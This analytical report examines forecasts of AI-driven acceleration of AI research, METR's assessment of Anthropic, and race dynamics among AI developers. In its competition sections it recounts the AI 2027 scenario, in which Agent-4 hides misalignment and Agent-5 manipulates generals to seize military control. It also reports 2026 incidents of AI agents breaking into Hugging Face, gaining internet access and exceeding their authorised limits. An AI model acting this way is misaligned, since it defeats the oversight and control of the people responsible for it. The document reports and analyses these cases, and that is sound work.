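The poll behind the SAR's multiplier doesn't settle the matter either. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that a tenth of the computing power would cut progress to 40% fits a Cobb-Douglas function with γ at about 0.4. Under that function, 30 times as much labour yields nearly 8 times as much research, which is how they got their 7. But the guess also fits a CES function with σ at 0.5 and γ at one sixth, under which 30 times as much labour yields about 5 times as much research and no amount of labour yields more than 6 times as much. That limit would make their next step, tripling the result for 30 times as many workers, impossible.

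Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models (by a factor of about 2.5 a year) than for small ones (1.5). This may mean that some discoveries help only at a larger scale. If so, experiments may also have to keep growing, and a company that stopped adding chips would make fewer of these discoveries, however many AI researchers it had.

People can be a bottleneck in the same way. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, automation can speed up research at most tenfold if researchers spend 10% of their time on something AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general ceiling, L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is human labour alone, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. With α at 0.9 and σ at 0, human researchers who move entirely to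 the remaining tasks can raise output tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.5 they can raise it a hundredfold, because extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of work on the others. The ceiling disappears only when AI can do every task.

### Better judgement instead of more experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland's main reply to both bottlenecks is that AI can make each experiment more valuable. If an AI chooses experiments so well that the company learns ten times as much from each one, progress can go far more than twice as fast with the same number of experiments. This could happen even if the AI can't help run them and running them takes half of the researchers' time, a case in which Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two.

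Research taste is also a good answer to the CES argument. Whitfill and Wu count researchers but not how good they are, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Unlike extra researchers, better taste multiplies what the company gets from its chips, so it raises the ceiling on progress. The main question is then how far taste can improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible AI could get at least 1,000 times as much from its experiments as the best humans do. They argue that the best researchers are well ahead of good ones, with no sign of a plateau at the top, and that human brains are unlikely to be close to the limit. These are reasons to expect some room for improvement, but not any particular amount. Some experiments may also be uninformative however well chosen, because the only way to learn how a large model behaves is to train it.

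The AI Futures Project built the takeoff part of its December 2025 model around this idea. In the model, once AI has taken over coding, better coding matters less and less because the company is short of chips for experiments. Research taste then drives the fastest takeoffs through what the team calls a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste speeds up research, which improves the AI's taste further, and each doubling of its abilities takes less time than the last. This happens only if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In some simulations, AI progresses from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence in months, and in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

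The new model made a fast takeoff look less likely. With Lifland's settings, superintelligence followed within a year of an automated coder (AC) in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. He raised these to 30% and 60% for his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. The April supplement had given a 50% chance of superintelligence within about a year, but it counted from a harder milestone, which explains some of the difference. Kokotajlo considered the new model the best one available, but trusted its forecast of takeoff speed less than its forecast of when coding would be automated.

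More chips could also restart a stalled loop. As AI gets better, companies earn more from it and can buy more computing power, which improves the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues add this feedback loop to their model using a framework that Davidson and three economists published in April 2026. Progress can then accelerate even if the software loop is too weak on its own, provided the two loops together are strong enough. But companies have to wait for factories, power and buildings, so this kind of takeoff would be slower than one driven by software.

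### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration. They multiplied three numbers. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates on its own.

The first is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. They set this to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much better AI gets when algorithms improve. They measured it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The third is how much research effort increases when AI gets better. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort too, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

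The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. The paper concludes that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

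Some of the inputs make the loop look stronger than it was. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Even if it were right, it would cover only people's own work, and research also depends on chips. Cunningham and colleagues also assumed that research effort kept growing at its earlier rate, although OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would mean companies were getting less progress from each unit of effort.

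Other inputs may make the loop look weaker than it is. The 9% is an average over more than a year, during which AI was becoming more useful. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, well above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. If that is right, and research effort still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the loop was already strong enough at 9%.

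So the calculation doesn't show that the loop is safely below the threshold, but it identifies which numbers matter most. Companies could publish several of them, such as how much of their research budget goes to running AI models.

Crossing the threshold could also produce a short spurt instead of a lasting explosion. AI is likely to help most with tasks where a program can check the result, such as making existing code run faster. If a chip already runs at 50% of its theoretical efficiency, the best possible code can only double its speed. If training consists of two equally expensive parts and AI improves only one of them, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Progress would then slow unless AI also got better at improving the other part. An explosion could also remain narrow, producing AI that is extremely good at optimising algorithms and mathematics while messier work improves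 much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an explosion in all abilities at once.

All of these estimates, from Kokotajlo and Lifland's in April 2025 to Cunningham and colleagues' in September 2026, predate METR's November report on Anthropic. Faster progress at Anthropic makes a strong feedback loop more plausible, but doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself, because the condition for that assumes constant staff and chips, and AI companies have been adding both.

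## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

The loop can't start until AI makes researchers noticeably faster, and one well-known experiment found that it made experienced programmers slower. In early 2025, METR had 16 open-source developers work on 246 real tasks from large software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

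This result is long out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The models were from early 2025, and the developers knew their own code so well that an assistant had little to add. But the developers had just done the work and were still wrong about whether AI had helped them, which is a reason for caution about every later figure based on asking staff.

### The trouble with asking people

The uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 mentioned earlier comes from newer data that METR (2026) released in February. METR thought this range was too low because the developers who expected the most from AI tended not to take part. That problem gets worse as AI gets more useful, so researchers also use surveys.

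When METR (2026) introduced its survey of AI use that May, it called surveys useful but flawed, because people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. The survey asked separately about working speed and the value of the work, which can differ a lot. For example, an engineer might use AI to build a dashboard in ten minutes that would have taken eight hours by hand. She is 48 times faster at that task, but if she would never have spent eight hours on it, the dashboard may be worth little more than ten minutes of her time.

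Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have further problems. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The reported gains have nevertheless grown quickly. In a post on the forum LessWrong, wunan relays figures from an earlier Anthropic system card, a document published about a new model. Heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, so a few people must have given very large answers. By April 2026 the average was 4. In October, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, which The Indian Express describes as double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

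METR considered these last answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and individual gains don't measure the company's overall gain. The polls also covered different people using different models, so they don't form a consistent series.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

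Much better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

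METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal data. METR's list of that data, which Zvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, surveys by team, code output and spending on running AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics.

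METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are ones that a program or another AI model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely. Because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, METR reasoned that speeding up the whole company would take a remarkable increase in something else. Zvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR is therefore unlikely to have simply found what it was looking for. Most, but not all, of the project's staff came to accept the doubling.

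### What "twice as fast" refers to

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. A simple average of test scores would be a poor guide to progress over several years, because old tests become too easy, new ones replace them, and few models have taken the same set. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.1, a model ten points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and a model 30 points above it scores 95%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took overlapping sets of tests.

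Steady gains in ECI points have coincided with exponential growth in the length of tasks that models complete. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the time horizon at an 80% success rate doubles with about every five points gained. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. At 1.9 times that rate, it would double about every two months, if the rule still held.

METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. Other ways of analysing the scores produce different estimates.

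| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

The 95% interval covers only random variation in the scores under one method. Across methods, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be little to explain.

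METR got 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the Haiku card, because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training finished between July and October. Zvi argues that they make a big difference. They rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then carried on at the old rate, which the public models alone can't do. However, nobody outside can test these newer models.

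### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. The figure is for the acceleration at that point, not over the whole year. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up when it began in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards, so AI may have sustained faster growth that something else started.

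Epoch AI compared several curves with the history of four measures of AI capability, including the ECI, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This new way of training and using models would have made the scores rise faster even if researchers had worked without AI.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This removes the most obvious alternative to AI as the explanation, since more compute is the usual way to get better models, but companies could also have bought more chips for experiments, more training data and more staff. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the speed-up to companies raising their spending and other inputs more quickly. They don't settle how large a part AI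 played.

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research there mainly by helping people rather than by contributing on its own, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, but the pace of research could increase further by default.

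METR also looked for bottlenecks that might soon stop the acceleration, and found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data for the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Lifland and colleagues' November forecast used a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, which follows from METR's figures of 1.9 for the total speed-up and 80% for AI's share of it. If the causes add up, AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 gain over the old pace, or 0.72, which makes its speed-up 1.72. If the causes multiply, AI's speed-up is 1.9 to the power 0.8, or 1.67. Both round to 1.7, so the choice of method matters much less than the uncertainty in METR's inputs. With the same 80% share and the additive method, a total speed-up of 1.3 would mean 1.24 from AI, and a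 total of 3 would mean 2.6.

### From the company's pace to the researchers' speed

For a company to progress 1.7 times as fast because of AI, its researchers must work far more than 1.7 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

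Cotra starts from a doubling in the pace of overall progress, which comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If each source used to supply half, algorithms must now contribute three times as much as before, because they have to add an amount equal to the entire old total. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. This gives Cotra a range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

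Next she accounts for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, research output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²). Finally, she accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, so AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. She estimates that the necessary labour uplift is about 10 after several months of faster progress, but says it could be substantially more or less.

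Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

The table runs the calculation forwards to show what various claims about labour would mean for the whole company. It weights labour and experiments equally, as Cotra does, assumes that algorithms used to supply half of all progress, and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

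| Labour uplift | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

A speed-up of 1.7 due to AI would therefore require a labour uplift of about 6, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. Cotra points out that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because many other answers would also fall within her wide range.

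Her result also depends on the weight given to labour. Greenblatt has suggested 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With those weights, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast would take a labour uplift of 3.5 to 7.4. With a labour weight of 0.4, it would take 5.7 to 15.6. If labour can't easily replace experiments, even unlimited labour may not be enough. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour could at most double research effort, but doubling the overall pace requires 2.5 to 3 times as much. If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, then experiments limit research less than that example assumes, or AI has made experiments more valuable.

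### Estimating uplift from code

Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked how much an eightfold increase in code would raise a researcher's total output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work.

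With a Cobb-Douglas function, the answer is the square root of 8, or 2.8. The surprising part is that the answer barely changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other. Working through his equations gives these results:

| How easily coding replaces other work (σ) | How much faster AI must make coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
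| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time elsewhere, so producing eight times as much code would take an enormous speed-up in coding. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. These two effects almost cancel. Kwa could also rule out the extreme case in which other work strictly limits the value of code, because a sensible researcher would then have no use for more than twice as much code as before and would never write it.

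All this assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. Dividing the eightfold increase in code per person by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the uplift to 2.1. Researchers also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, also of METR, objected that if AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, which gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa replied that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

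Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. With Greenblatt's weights, that makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast if algorithms supply half of it. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace. These figures are much lower than Cotra's estimate of 10 for October, partly because Kwa left out help with tasks other than coding. AI would have to have become far more useful between spring and autumn to explain the rest of the gap. The staff surveys suggest it did, but neither calculation shows this.

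### What could make the estimate wrong

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra notes that the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current acceleration. METR was allowed to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it said that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to keep competitors from going faster.

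Later assessments may be easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access to its systems as its own risk staff have. This arrangement, which is separate from the eleven-week assessment, lets METR publish without prior approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

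The benchmarks may exaggerate progress because they favour tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning improves performance most. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

Data from Google and OpenAI illustrate the concern. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes in Google's work and about 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. ECI scores would predict task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference, but not all of it, arises because an expert in a particular field may finish a benchmark task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR times.

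These data measure something different from METR's. A model can save a researcher hours even if it often fails when working alone, because she can correct a half-finished result or hand over dozens of short tasks. So short horizons are compatible with a real speed-up, especially if it comes from assisting researchers. They are harder to reconcile with staff doing everything ten times as fast, unless Anthropic's internal models are far ahead or most of the saving comes from work that people finish. However, METR notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact.

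An ordinary pace can also look like an acceleration when compared with a slow period, and METR sees reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. According to Naam, much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can gain points quickly by adopting methods that others have already proved, and its pace should drop once it catches up. The industry-wide ECI, meanwhile, has risen steadily for years.

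The figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included, which may point to the same problem. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, making their scores less comparable with Anthropic's. The two explanations call for different corrections, and METR did not choose between them. Even at 1.4, the industry would be speeding up, but by less than half as much as the headline figure for Anthropic suggests.

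METR also gives reasons why the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended, which an average over a whole year can hide. The pace in the following months could also be higher than any figure for October as Anthropic automates more of its research.

### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. According to Cotra's description of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, not to more compute or other inputs.

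In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

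METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI research.

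By early November, Anthropic had changed its wording, saying in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. They disagree over a gap much smaller than METR's margin of error, and the answer depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic had a faster stretch earlier, the ratio under the policy would be lower than 1.9. The answer also depends on how much of the doubling AI must account for. An acceleration that is 80% due to AI is plausibly the result of automation, as the policy requires, but if AI alone had to account for the whole doubling, a speed-up of 1.7 would not be enough.

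On the day METR's assessment appeared, McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to release its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to the policy.

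## How competition pushes developers to continue

A company whose newest model behaves suspiciously can stop using it and investigate. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders are tempted to do this, but rivals are close behind.

### What the race does in the story

Kokotajlo's team put OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind it, and DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026. There is little evidence for the six-month estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that OpenAI already had something as good as R1 a few months before that.

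In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, equal to 3 million Nvidia H100 chips. Half of that has been added since mid-2025: the equivalent of 800,000 H100s from domestic production, 450,000 from smuggling and 250,000 from legal imports. DeepCent has good researchers, but this supply leaves it with too few chips.

The race is OpenBrain's main reason for automating research before anything else, and it also encourages secrecy. OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model is dangerous, but the company also wants to concentrate on using it for research. Few people are in a position to challenge the company's judgement. Apart from the spies, only about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, and just ten of those employees work on alignment, the problem of giving a model the aims its developers intended.

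The parties that ask for limits are mostly those that are behind. In July 2027 the trailing American companies push for rules to slow OpenBrain, which by then has the president's support. China, with half of OpenBrain's computing power, wants an arms control treaty and approaches American diplomats, without success.

### How the endings follow from the vote

By September 2027 Agent-4 has raised the research progress multiplier to 50, so any delay would sacrifice a lot of progress. DeepCent is two months behind, and two months at that rate equal 100 months of unaided algorithmic progress, or more than eight years, if good ideas don't run out first. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and the tests that raised the alarm are known to produce false positives. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let the company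 continue at almost full speed.

In the race ending, the committee accepts this. The fixes remove the warning signs but not the cause, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 as planned. In November, China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. In 2028, Agent-5 warns American generals about Chinese weapons to get more control over the military, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. At each stage, people hand over more control because they fear the other side.

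In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead because it is cautious. Its safer model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five American rivals and sell OpenBrain most of their chips. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's share. It regains a small lead, but when some people beg for more time in April 2028, it refuses because DeepCent is still close. The vote to slow down postpones the competitive pressure by about six months, and only because the government shut down its American rivals.

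### Why careful teams might still race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed in *Racing to the Precipice* that competing teams could take enormous risks even if they understood those risks perfectly. The committee might simply have made a bad decision, but competition could also explain its choice.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than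 skipping precautions does.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and lower safety makes disaster more likely if it does, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so more teams and more enmity both mean less safety. If μ/(en) is above 1, every team takes full precautions.

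If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ (delta). To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. A leader that is 0.2 ahead, with enmity at 1, accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 60%.

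The table shows the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities usually raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close, has more reason to gamble. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams slightly reduces the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to gamble.

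### How well the model fits AI companies

Safety measures slow AI companies down. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), stricter security caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Companies also know much more about one another than they did in 2013, when Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams effectively didn't know even their own capability. Companies now test their models on the same benchmarks and can study each other's public releases, which puts them closer to the riskier right-hand side of the table.

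Other assumptions in the model match real AI development poorly. The model has one finishing line, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in reality a company in third place could also lose control of a powerful AI system. Teams in the model choose their safety level once and know the exact risk, while real companies learn about risks as they go and may disagree about how serious they are. The model also leaves out that companies can lose customers or face investigations after a minor accident, which gives them a reason to be cautious.

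It is also hard to tell from a company's behaviour whether it continues because of competition, since executives who think the risk is small would continue even without rivals.

### Pauses and promises in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the model's rule s = Δ/e, in which a company's caution depends on how far ahead it is.

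Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or shelved work without making it conditional on a rival doing the same, which fits less well with the idea that competition pushes developers to continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits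 in tests.

But the pauses were short. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after it had stopped. If its rivals were three to nine months behind, as in the story, the pause would have used up between 4% and 12% of its lead. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and had not verified the company's repairs.

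The 2026 pauses also followed known break-ins and escapes, which are much harder to dismiss than OpenBrain's ambiguous warning signs. As far as the public record shows, no company with a rival two months behind has yet had to decide, on inconclusive evidence, whether to stop using a model that does most of its research. The pauses show that companies will stop briefly after a serious incident, but they are little evidence of what a company would do in that situation.

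### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

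In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies want limits and the leader resists them, whereas in 2026 two of the leading companies asked for them. Their request still fits the model, because a leader may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) argue that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and that the companies therefore want rules that bind them all at once.

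The companies' actual promises were more modest. Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators, and Altman pledged to match that. Evaluators may notice danger sooner, but they don't by themselves slow anyone down. "Pacing" can also describe different speeds. IFP, an American think tank, notes that deliberately paced automated research could still improve AI much faster than it improves today. METR later assessed that Anthropic's progress was speeding up when Amodei's essay appeared.

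Governments have been less willing to limit development. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that expects its rivals to cheat has little reason to hold back.

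Relations with China also improved slightly. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described the American government as preferring voluntary measures and rapid adoption, and the Chinese government as wanting to build its own institutions for governing AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. This is already more cooperation than China gets in *AI 2027* before the vote, but talking about incidents doesn't restrict what either country can build.

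### Whether race stories cause races

A story about a race could help start one. An official who reads that China is two months behind and that the winner will control the future has a reason to speed up development and refuse a treaty. Such a story makes the lead look smaller and coming second look worse, and in the model both changes reduce safety. Chinese officials can read the same story and conclude that they should hurry too.

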